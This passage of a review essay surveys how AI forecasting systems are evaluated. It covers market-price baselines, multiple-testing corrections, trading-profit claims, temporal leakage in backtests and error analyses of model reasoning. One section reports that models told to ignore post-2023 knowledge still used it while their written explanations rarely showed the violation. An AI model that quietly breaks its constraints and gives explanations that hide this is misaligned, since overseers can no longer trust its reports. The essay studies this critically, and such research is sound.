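The correction is needed because, with an ordinary 95% interval, 2.5% of forecasters with no real edge over the market appear to beat it by luck. Before the correction, 437 entries were significantly worse than the market and 90 were not. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would still appear to beat it. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, did appear to beat it.

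Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false findings to an average of 5% of those it declares. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/527, and accepts every result up to the last one below its threshold. Among the apparent winners, Cassi's system had the smallest p-value, 0.004, but the threshold for the smallest is about 0.0001. The superforecasters' p-value of 0.017 was also far above the second threshold, about 0.0002. In the other direction, hundreds of entries had very small p-values, and the threshold for the 442nd was much higher, at 0.042.

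The lack of winners is weaker evidence than the large number of losers, because a group of five or fewer winners could not have passed the test, however large their leads. With 2,000 redraws, the test's smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, which is above the thresholds for the first five places. Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters deserve an uncorrected test, because other people had singled them out in July. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark before it had any scores. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had come top on largely the same questions.

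Dominus says that the 442 losers did worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the due-date price, which is ten days newer. An entry that copied the shown price perfectly would trail the due-date price by 0.0076 on average, and over enough questions it would count as a significant loser. The institute uses the due-date price because it is a fair standard for systems that can look up current prices, but it is too strict for a plain model. On the published leaderboard, 239 of the 273 entries score no better than the due-date price, while 204 score no better than the shown price.

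A forecast close to the market price is not necessarily a copy of it. In one anonymous entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. But half of all market questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and on those questions a competent forecaster will often come close to the market price. A system may also have looked up a live price, or learned from human forecasts in its training data. GPT-4.5's 26 exact matches are harder to explain without copying, because its prompt contained the same numbers.

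### Federal Reserve decisions

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecasting system with the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The backtest started with the November 2024 meeting and included controls on what the model could already know. Good Judgment and Harford both report that the AI system did about as well as the market.

Good Judgment finds the likely reason in the system's own explanations. For the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong. A model's account of its reasoning may be incomplete, but a forecaster that starts from the market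 price and changes it little will score about the same as the market.

Superforecasters have reportedly done better. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* cites an earlier *Financial Times* analysis in which they were 30% more accurate than futures markets on these decisions in 2024–2025. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90%. One success at 100% is weak evidence of better judgment, although Good Judgment presents it as a sign of that. If the cut happens, a forecast of 1.00 scores only 0.0064 better than one of 0.92. If it does not, the forecast of 1.00 scores 0.154 worse, a loss equal to the gain from 24 successes.

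The Fed sets rates eight times a year, so the July comparison can cover only about 14 decisions. Most are easy to predict by the day of the meeting. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in which the prediction market Kalshi made no errors on Fed decisions, while other forecasters were wrong only once, in September 2024, when the Fed made an unexpectedly large cut. One surprise can therefore decide the ranking, and a tie with the market over 14 meetings is weak evidence of how well a model would forecast harder questions.

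Good Judgment goes further and says an AI system anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist market overreactions. That may be true of the system in this test, but developers can build a forecaster without giving it market prices.

### Combining a model with the market

A study can take its questions from a prediction market without comparing the model's forecasts with the market's prices. Li and colleagues took their questions from Polymarket and list the missing comparison as a limitation. They also summarize a 2025 study by Nel, in which leading models were overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and mostly did worse than a forecast that gave every question the overall rate of Yes.

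Alur and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, made the most informative comparison with prices. They ran their AIA Forecaster on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, with and without search, and with and without the market price. When they withheld the price, they also blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. The table gives the Brier scores.

| | Without the price | With the price |
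|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the model again did worse than the price, even with the price in its prompt. With search, it did better than the price, even when the price was not in its prompt. Without search, adding the price to the prompt gave 42% of the improvement that search gave, which makes sense because a price reflects much of the news that a search would find. This may help explain why earlier studies, which put prices in the prompts, found little benefit from search.

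The market price helped much less here than in ForecastBench's paired runs. It improved the score from 0.116 to 0.103, which is about 2 points on ForecastBench's index, compared with almost 16 in the paired runs. Much of the difference is probably due to how old the models' knowledge was when they made their forecasts. The 76 questions date from July 2024, less than two months after the training data of OpenAI's o3 ended, whereas a live question may come a year or more after a model's training. When Alur and colleagues ran their system without search on live questions in August 2025, it scored 0.361, far worse than it would have by always answering 0.5.

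Alur and colleagues' harder test uses 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that closed between April and May 2025. It leaves out markets that were open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. They asked about each market at five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). A blend that gave the model a weight of 0.33 and the market 0.67 scored 0.106, better than either alone.

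A less accurate forecaster can improve a better one if it makes different mistakes. For any two forecasts,

blend's score = w × model's score + (1 − w) × market's score − w(1 − w) × D

where w is the model's weight and D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. With w = 0.33, the first two terms come to 0.116, which is worse than the market. To reach 0.106, D must be about 0.043, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.21 between the model's probability and the market's. Some weight on the model helps whenever D is larger than the model's deficit, here 0.015. For a pure copier D is zero, and blending its forecasts with the market's changes nothing.

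The gain of 0.005 is small, and the test was a backtest, so temporal leakage remains possible. The five questions about each market share an outcome, so the 1,610 questions cover at most 322 separate outcomes. Alur and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47 for the model's weight, but this will be too narrow if their calculation treated the questions as independent. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the best weights favored the model instead of the market, with 0.87 on the model, and the blend scored 0.079, slightly worse than the model alone.

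In the live test of August 2025, 64 markets closed within days. The system scored 0.100 with search and the market scored 0.111, a difference that Alur and colleagues say is too small to distinguish from chance with so few markets. On 1,750 questions about markets that were still open, the average squared difference between forecast and price was 0.052, or a typical difference of 0.23. The system was therefore not reproducing prices, but nobody could yet tell whether its forecasts or the prices were more accurate.

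### Reports of trading profits

If a model's forecasts contain information that the market price does not yet reflect, its owner should be able to make money by trading on them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, reports two claims of such profits, which company founders made at a conference. One was that the forecasting company Preseen had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The other was that FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. The blogger believes both claims but gives no account statements or trading records, and both companies benefit from the publicity.

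The Kalshi claim is that a bot turned $35 into $2 million, a gain of about 57,000-fold (the post elsewhere rounds this up to 100,000-fold). With fair bets and no skill, the chance of reaching $2 million before going broke is 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. A single trader would be very unlikely to do this by luck, but it would be less surprising for the luckiest of a great many traders, and those who lose their money rarely present their results at conferences. Judging the claim would require this bot's full trading record, the number of similar bots that started, and their results.

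Preseen placed third in the Spring Metaculus Cup, and its bot won a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. Other people scored both results, which makes some real skill plausible. A profit of this kind still does not show that the bot forecasts better than the market in general, because a trader chooses which prices to bet against, and a bot can search hundreds of small markets a week for mistakes. Many such mistakes are worth only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. When the blogger asked whether the founder could repeat the gain, the answer was no, because the bot had already made the easiest profits and similar bots were now competing for the rest.

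An experiment that reports every model it tested gives a fairer picture. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a backtest in which researchers at Tsinghua University had several models trade Chinese stocks from the start of 2024 to April 2026. They removed information that identified the companies, so that the models could not simply remember what had happened to them. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%, while the index gained 36.9% and Kimi lost 24.2%. Qwen's result alone would give a very misleading idea of how well models trade.

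### Beating, matching and trailing a price

A forecaster that reliably beats a market price from the same moment has information or judgment that the price lacks. If the price is ten days older than the forecast, the lead may come only from more recent news. Replacing the shown price with the price on the due date adds 1.3 index points without any forecasting. A forecaster that beats the price may still depend on it, because copying the price and making a few good corrections is enough to produce a lead.

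Matching the market price is the weakest evidence of independent skill, because a model can do it by copying the price. The AIA Forecaster's tie with the market on 64 live questions is better evidence than the tie in the *Financial Times* test, because Alur and colleagues kept market prices from their system.

If a model was given the current market price and still forecast less accurately than the market, it would have done better to repeat the price. The forecasts of a model that was not given the price can be less accurate than the market's and still contain useful information, as the blend on the 1,610 questions suggests.

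Many questions people would like to ask a model have no market, so only the scores without a market price are relevant to them. Without a market price, plain models scored 51.5 on ForecastBench, barely above the 50 for always answering 0.5.

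## Tests on past questions and the leakage of answers

Live contests are slow because nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves. This took 42 days on average in the dataset for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A developer who wants to compare ten versions of a prompt this week would usually run a backtest instead, which uses questions that have already resolved and so gives scores at once.

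A backtest measures forecasting skill only if the model has no access to the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe how temporal leakage can occur through the choice of questions, the search engine and the model's training data.

### Answers that follow from the date of the test

Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a visit from a time traveller. The traveller comes from 2035 and asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade your answer, the correct answer must be Yes, because nobody could be sure of a No until 2040.

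The same reasoning works on ordinary questions. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher who gathers resolved questions in 2025 could include this one. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved No. If a model infers that the question had resolved by 2025, it can deduce the answer without any information about the Queen's health.

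Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In PROPHET, a dataset whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. If a model answers all such questions perfectly instead of getting a Brier score of 0.25 on them, its average score improves by about 0.01 on Halawi's dataset and 0.025 on PROPHET. The improvement on PROPHET is larger than the 0.020 gap between the best model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025.

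Halawi and colleagues avoided a related leak when choosing five forecast dates for each question. A question such as "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" resolves early only if the answer is Yes. Spacing the dates between the question's opening and its resolution would have revealed which questions resolved early, so they spaced them between the opening and the official closing date.

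Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event leak answers in another way, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One question in such a dataset is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they call the judgment subjective. Even weak classifiers answered the dataset's yes-or-no questions with over 80% accuracy.

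Researchers can avoid the problem of early resolution by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the time of the test. This leaves fewer questions, but a question's inclusion in the test no longer hints at its answer.

### Search results from after the forecast date

When a model can search the web during a backtest, developers usually restrict the search engine to pages from before the supposed forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize.

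Search results can leak information about later events even when every page is correctly dated, because a present-day search engine ranks the pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, though it became internationally famous only during the Covid pandemic. They suspect that later events influenced the ranking but cannot prove it.

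El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date filters fail. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, set the filter to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A model graded each page for information from after that date. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had a page that directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

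Their examples show why checking the date on a page is not enough. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which was enough to answer a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

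El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages to the model gpt-oss-120b for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages (0.244), and 0.108 with only the pages that contained major leaks. Leaks would probably improve the score less in an ordinary backtest, because here the search had revealed the answer to every question, and the model did not have to find the leaks among dozens of other pages.

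Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for leaks in the models' written reasoning. They split each explanation into single claims and found the earliest date each became public. They also reran the model with different subsets of the claims to see how much each one moved the forecast. On 827 questions that resolved after all three models had finished training, claims from after the forecast date accounted for at most 0.6% of the total influence on the forecasts when the models had no search, and 17% to 19% when they had date-filtered search.

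Their remedy is a program that checks the date of every claim, searches again to replace the late ones, and passes only the approved claims to the model for its final forecast. On 1,942 older questions, this reduced the leakage rate by 83% to 89% compared with filtered search alone, and worsened the Brier score by only 0.003 to 0.015. But the check covers only what the model writes down, and the model that makes the final forecast may still have learned the outcome in training.

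### Approximate training cutoffs

To guard against leakage from training, researchers can test a model on questions that resolved after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. However, developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and do not guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The published date may cover only the main stage of training, after which developers may add data on user preferences.

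OpenAI gave October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. Officials did not announce the meeting until 8 November. The model might have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit.

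A model's release date is a firmer limit on its knowledge than its stated cutoff, as long as nobody later changes the model or adds recent news to its hidden instructions. Paleka and colleagues also consider it prudent to leave a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. But the newest models have the fewest resolved questions after their cutoffs, and a fair comparison of several models needs questions that came after all of their cutoffs. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for ways to use older questions too.

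### Leakage and fresher knowledge

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Researchers take better scores before the cutoff as a sign that the model has memorized the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check cannot separate leakage from the legitimate advantage of more recent background information. A model whose training data ends in December has more background on an event in January than on one the following October, even if the data includes neither outcome.

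They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorized the answers. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured its Brier score relative to the human crowd's. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The standard check would therefore have wrongly flagged four of the five models for leakage.

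The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, passed mainly because its recent cutoff left only a short period to test. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that period, March to July 2026, none had a significant gap, and GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

Adding more questions does not show how much of a score difference comes from leakage. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it. Without leakage, its score on the older questions might still have been 0.15, in which case fresher knowledge could explain the whole difference. Or it might have been 0.20, in which case leakage explains all of it. The observed scores are the same either way. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a backtest is free of leakage either, because the older questions may have been harder and leakage may have made up the difference.

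### How much a partial leak improves the score

Zhang and Stadie also derive a formula for the benefit of a leak. Let h be the honest forecast, which the model would have made without leaked information, and let o be the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose the leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from h to o:

forecast = (1 − w)h + wo

The remaining error is then

forecast − o = (1 − w)(h − o)

The Brier score squares the error, so the cost falls from (h − o)² to (1 − w)²(h − o)². The share of the cost that disappears is

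1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

The table shows this for an honest forecast of 0.30 on an event that happens.

| Fraction w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

With w = 0.3, the model still seems quite unsure, but its error has fallen by half. Vague knowledge of what came later can therefore be enough to distort a backtest, even if the model does not remember the outcome itself.

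The absolute gain is also larger when the honest forecast was further from the outcome, so leakage improves scores most on surprising outcomes. With an honest forecast of 0.90, the squared error is only 0.01, and the same w reduces it by 0.005 instead of 0.25.

The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the truth. To test it, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, including news-style documents about forecasting questions, except that they removed the questions' outcomes from the second copy's documents. One document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted most of these results within the margin of error, but it overestimated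 the gain on the hardest questions.

### Two ways to measure leakage

To measure leakage, researchers need information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources.

The first way to detect leakage is to use a known training cutoff. A model's background knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff, but outcomes in its training data stop there abruptly. If the score suddenly worsens at the cutoff, that suggests leakage. In the experiment with the two copies, this jump was 0.052 for the copy that had seen the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. The jump overstated the leakage, because seeing the outcomes improved the score by only 0.024 on average. One reason is that 83% of the outcomes in the documents were No, so the copy that had seen them learned to lean towards No. This made its forecasts after the cutoff worse and widened the jump.

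The second source is a control model whose training ended before the test period began. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's worsens from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same questions. If fresher knowledge and question difficulty affect both models equally, they account for 0.03 of the tested model's 0.05 increase, and leakage accounts for the other 0.02. Adding that 0.02 to the tested model's score on the older questions gives an adjusted score of 0.17.

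This result depends heavily on the choice of control. A weak model makes little use of fresh knowledge, so its score changes little over time and the method overestimates leakage. Zhang and Stadie estimated leakage of 0.055 for Qwen3.5 when the control was the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, but found no significant leakage when it was GPT-5, a much closer match.

They found none in four other models with this method either, although all five had seemed to leak answers when they compared only the scores before and after the cutoffs. They also looked for jumps at the cutoffs of DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using other companies' models as controls, and again found nothing significant.

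The only positive result came from comparing GPT-5.5 with forecasts that OpenAI's earlier models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is suggestive, but only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and the comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller, non-significant drop of 0.034.

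The negative results rule out only large leaks. The tests could reliably detect a leak only if it improved the Brier score by about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model and the method. A leak that improved it by 0.02 would probably go unnoticed.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An easier approach is to instruct the model to use only information from before a certain date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this worked in about 82.5% of cases when the question was directly about a later fact, such as who is president, but in only about 19.2% when later information affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model restricted to information from before 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, as planned. Models often answered 2021, because their training data included the postponement caused by the pandemic. Later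 information mostly affects forecasting questions in this indirect way.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to forecast about 477 Metaculus questions using only knowledge from before January 2023. This instruction closed 48% of the gap in forecasting performance between questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs and questions that resolved after them.

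Leakage may explain only part of the remaining gap. A model that used only knowledge from before 2023 would be forecasting events in 2025 from two years away, and would do worse on them than on events in 2023. The human crowd scored about the same on both sets (0.232 and 0.243), but people made those forecasts when each question opened, so their scores don't show how much the longer horizon matters. The timing of the models' decline is better evidence of leakage. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. If the models had followed the instruction, their scores should not have changed at those dates.

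The models' explanations rarely revealed the problem. Of the explanations from models trained specifically for reasoning, 98.8% contained no forbidden information, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067). But some violations were obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications and gave a probability of 1.00.

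Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning models followed the instruction much better than others on indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 70% of cases, and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 in about 14%. Gao and colleagues counted a success when the model changed its answer, whereas the other study used a Brier score, which is also affected by a small remaining pull towards the outcome. Even a small pull can remove much of the error, according to the w(2 − w) formula.

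Better prompts reduce leakage, but not enough for a clean backtest. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that had models first restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 51% to 66%, which still left about a third wrong. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events.

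### The claims of 2024

Several papers in 2024 reported that models forecast about as well as people, and much of the evidence came from backtests. The most careful backtest was by Halawi and colleagues. Their 914 test questions all opened after June 1, 2023, later than their models' stated cutoffs, and their system searched historical news. It scored 0.179, worse than the human crowd's 0.149. It beat the crowd only on selected forecasts. On the 51% where the crowd's forecast lay between 0.3 and 0.7, it scored 0.238 against the crowd's 0.240, a difference within the margin of error. On the 22% that also had an early forecast date and at least five relevant articles from the search, it scored 0.240 against 0.247. Leakage would mostly have helped the system, so its true deficit may have been larger than 0.03.

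*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) claimed human-level performance for a small group of model forecasters. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024) objects that the paper compared human forecasts from 15 April 2024 with model forecasts from a later date, and relied on Google's date filter to exclude news published between the two dates. FutureSearch declares a conflict of interest as a competitor, but the later audit of Google's filter supports this objection.

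In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety reported in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that their GPT-4o bot was 87.7% accurate on 177 past Metaculus events, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. The difference was half the stated margin of error. The test relied on GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff and date-restricted search to keep the answers from leaking.

Critics soon found problems with both safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming* (2024), searched for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of one of the bot's example questions, with a date limit of October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. Danny Halawi pointed out that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House in late October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question in the dataset.

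Halawi reran the bot on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. It scored 0.195, much worse than the crowd's 0.141, so its claimed superhuman forecasting did not extend to these newer questions. Because the rerun used different questions, it does not prove that leakage caused the original result.

A fourth paper, by Schoenegger and colleagues, had a statistical problem instead. It used only 31 questions and treated two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. FutureSearch points out that by this standard, someone who always answers 0.5 is equivalent to the paper's human crowd, which scored 0.19.

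In Metaculus's live contests, professional forecasters stayed clearly ahead of the bots until mid-2025. Claims in 2024 that models had matched human forecasters were therefore premature. The evidence for near-parity in 2026 comes from live results rather than tests on past questions.

### When a backtest can be trusted

A backtest is most credible when every question was written before its outcome was known, resolved after the model's release, and could have resolved either way by the time of the test. A forecaster that uses search should see only copies of web pages saved before the outcomes were known. FutureSearch has built such a test, but it ranks the saved pages using live Google results, so later events can influence which pages the model sees first.

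When researchers must use older questions, they can use a known cutoff or a matched control to estimate leakage, and report the smallest leak their test could have detected. A claimed gain smaller than that could come from undetected leakage. Alur and colleagues gained 0.005 in their backtest by blending the AIA Forecaster with market prices, which is far less than the smallest leak Zhang and Stadie could reliably detect.

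Poor results are easier to trust than good ones, because leakage usually improves scores. In the same backtest, the AIA Forecaster on its own did worse than the market, and leakage is unlikely to explain that. Backtests can also help developers choose between two versions of a system if both have the same access to leaked information. Otherwise, a version that searches more thoroughly may win only because it finds more leaked answers.

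## Error analyses of model forecasts

A Brier score combines several kinds of error in one number. A model can get the same score whether it misremembers a similar past event, misreads the news, or reasons well but states a poor probability. To tell these errors apart, researchers test the steps of a forecast separately. The form of the question also matters. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models did worse when the prompt presented the question as a story, even though the news articles were the same.

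### Memory of past events

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* tests how well models recall 100 Kalshi events that predate their training cutoffs. Recall was best for entertainment and worst for weather and politics. Many of the weather and political questions were about details from a particular day, such as the highest temperature in Miami or a president's approval rating.

The models also differed in how well they detected gaps in their memory. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to remember events in every category but were wrong about almost all the weather and political ones.

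Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, examined whether wrong memories go together with poor forecasts. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,300 Polymarket markets that had closed in 2023 or 2024 and 1,350 that were still open. For each closed market, they asked each model whether it remembered the event and, if so, what the outcome was and which facts supported it. They counted a memory as partly correct if the outcome was right but some of the facts were wrong.

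For each market they wanted to explain, Bhaskara and colleagues then found the ten closed markets with the most similar descriptions, excluding any about the same event. They calculated what share of the ten the model had recalled correctly, partly correctly, wrongly or not at all. Their regression compares models on the same market and adjusts for each model's overall accuracy, so it measures whether a model does worse than usual when it recalls similar events poorly.

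If a model remembers one more of the ten similar markets wrongly rather than partly correctly, its expected squared error is about 0.02 higher (coefficient 0.20). If it does not remember that market at all, the error is about 0.007 higher (coefficient 0.07). Fully correct memories were no better than partly correct ones, so remembering the right outcome seems to matter more than remembering the details.

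The study is observational, so thin coverage of a subject in the training data could cause both the wrong memories and the poor forecasts. Bhaskara and colleagues asked each model about each market only once, and took markets in the order Polymarket's system returned them instead of sampling at random. In the study's favour, the relationship disappeared when they replaced the ten similar markets with unrelated ones.

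A bigger problem is that the study measures error on open markets, which have no outcomes yet, by the distance between the model's forecast and the market price. A model that disagrees with the price for good reason therefore counts as wrong. Better memory was associated with a smaller squared distance, but the association was not significant under a logarithmic measure (p = 0.38).

The closed markets have outcomes, but they closed around or before the end of the models' training data, and the prompt included an instruction to use any memory of the event. A good score may therefore only reflect recall of the outcome. Bhaskara and colleagues do not make clear which markets the coefficients of 0.20 and 0.07 come from. Their advice that developers reduce false memories before adding more knowledge is plausible, but testing it would require correcting those memories and measuring the forecasts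 again.

### From evidence to a conclusion

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* introduced Prophet Arena, a live benchmark of Kalshi events, 76% of them about sports. GPT-4o finds news through web search, and every model receives the same news and market prices, so differences between models come from how they use the evidence.

On a subset of 100 events, models did best with both news and prices, almost as well with prices alone, and worst with neither. To find out where the models' reasoning went wrong, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 score five stages of each written explanation from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The last column of the table gives the Brier scores on all 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025.

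| Model | Choosing sources | Extracting evidence | Combining evidence | Turning reasoning into a probability | Recognizing uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.94 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.75 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.74 | 0.197 |
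| Llama 4 Scout | 2.97 | 2.88 | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.87 | 0.219 |

The top four models were about equally good at choosing sources and extracting evidence. They differed most in combining the evidence, where GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.21 points. Ranking the five models by their scores for combining evidence gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score, except that Claude and Gemini are reversed.

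These scores come from a model judge. When people scored 170 of the explanations, their average ratings were within 0.5 points of the judge's. That is close enough to support the large differences in combining evidence, but most of the other gaps among the top four models are smaller than 0.5 points. A written explanation may also differ from the process that produced the forecast.

Prophet Arena also shows that models react slowly to late news. Several models forecast better than the market price well before an event resolved, but in the last hours the price was more accurate. The prompts included the latest price, so the models could have matched the market by repeating it. Limited search results may explain why the models lacked the newest information, but not why their forecasts differed from a price that already reflected it.

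### Differences between topics, and harmful news

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) put 150 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025, 25 on each of six topics, to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered every question twice, once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question was created. The table shows accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, averaged across the four models.

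| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Across all six topics, accuracy was 64% without news and 62% with it, but news seemed to help in finance and sports and hurt in entertainment and technology. Each topic had 25 questions, so a single question changes a model's accuracy on that topic by 4 points, and the smaller differences may be due to chance. The 38-point gap between geopolitics and finance is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't necessarily reflect skill. If most questions on a topic resolve No, a model can do well by usually answering No.

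The study's accuracy figures are more trustworthy than its Brier scores. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its reported Brier score is 0.40. If its probabilities had always favored the answers it gave, the score would have been no worse than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The prompt asked for a Yes or No and then a "confidence", which models probably interpreted in different ways. In one published example a model answers No with 0.34, apparently the probability of Yes, and in another it answers No with 0.85, apparently its confidence in No.

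Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

- **Recent headlines outweighed the longer record.** Asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6050 on June 13, a model without news said No because the index was near a level it had struggled to pass. With headlines about record highs, it said Yes.
- **Speculation counted as fact.** A model at first doubted that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading that they were "likely" to rise that far, it said Yes, although the government still had to put any increase into effect before the deadline.
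- **The news was about something else.** One question asked whether applications to MATS, an academic program, would open in March. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered a question about truckers' registrations.

These are individual cases, and Karkar and Chopra do not count how often each kind occurred. One of the prompts from *The Corroboration Illusion* includes a warning about news coverage that is meant to prevent mistakes like the one about tariffs.

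News helped much more in other tests. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Passages from an offline news archive improved accuracy by 9% to 18%, even though the archive search stopped a month before each question resolved. The benefit levelled off after five passages. The researchers had written the questions from news stories, so relevant earlier coverage was likely to exist. News also adds more to these questions than to yes-or-no questions, which already contain the possible answers, because an article can supply a name that the model would not have thought of.

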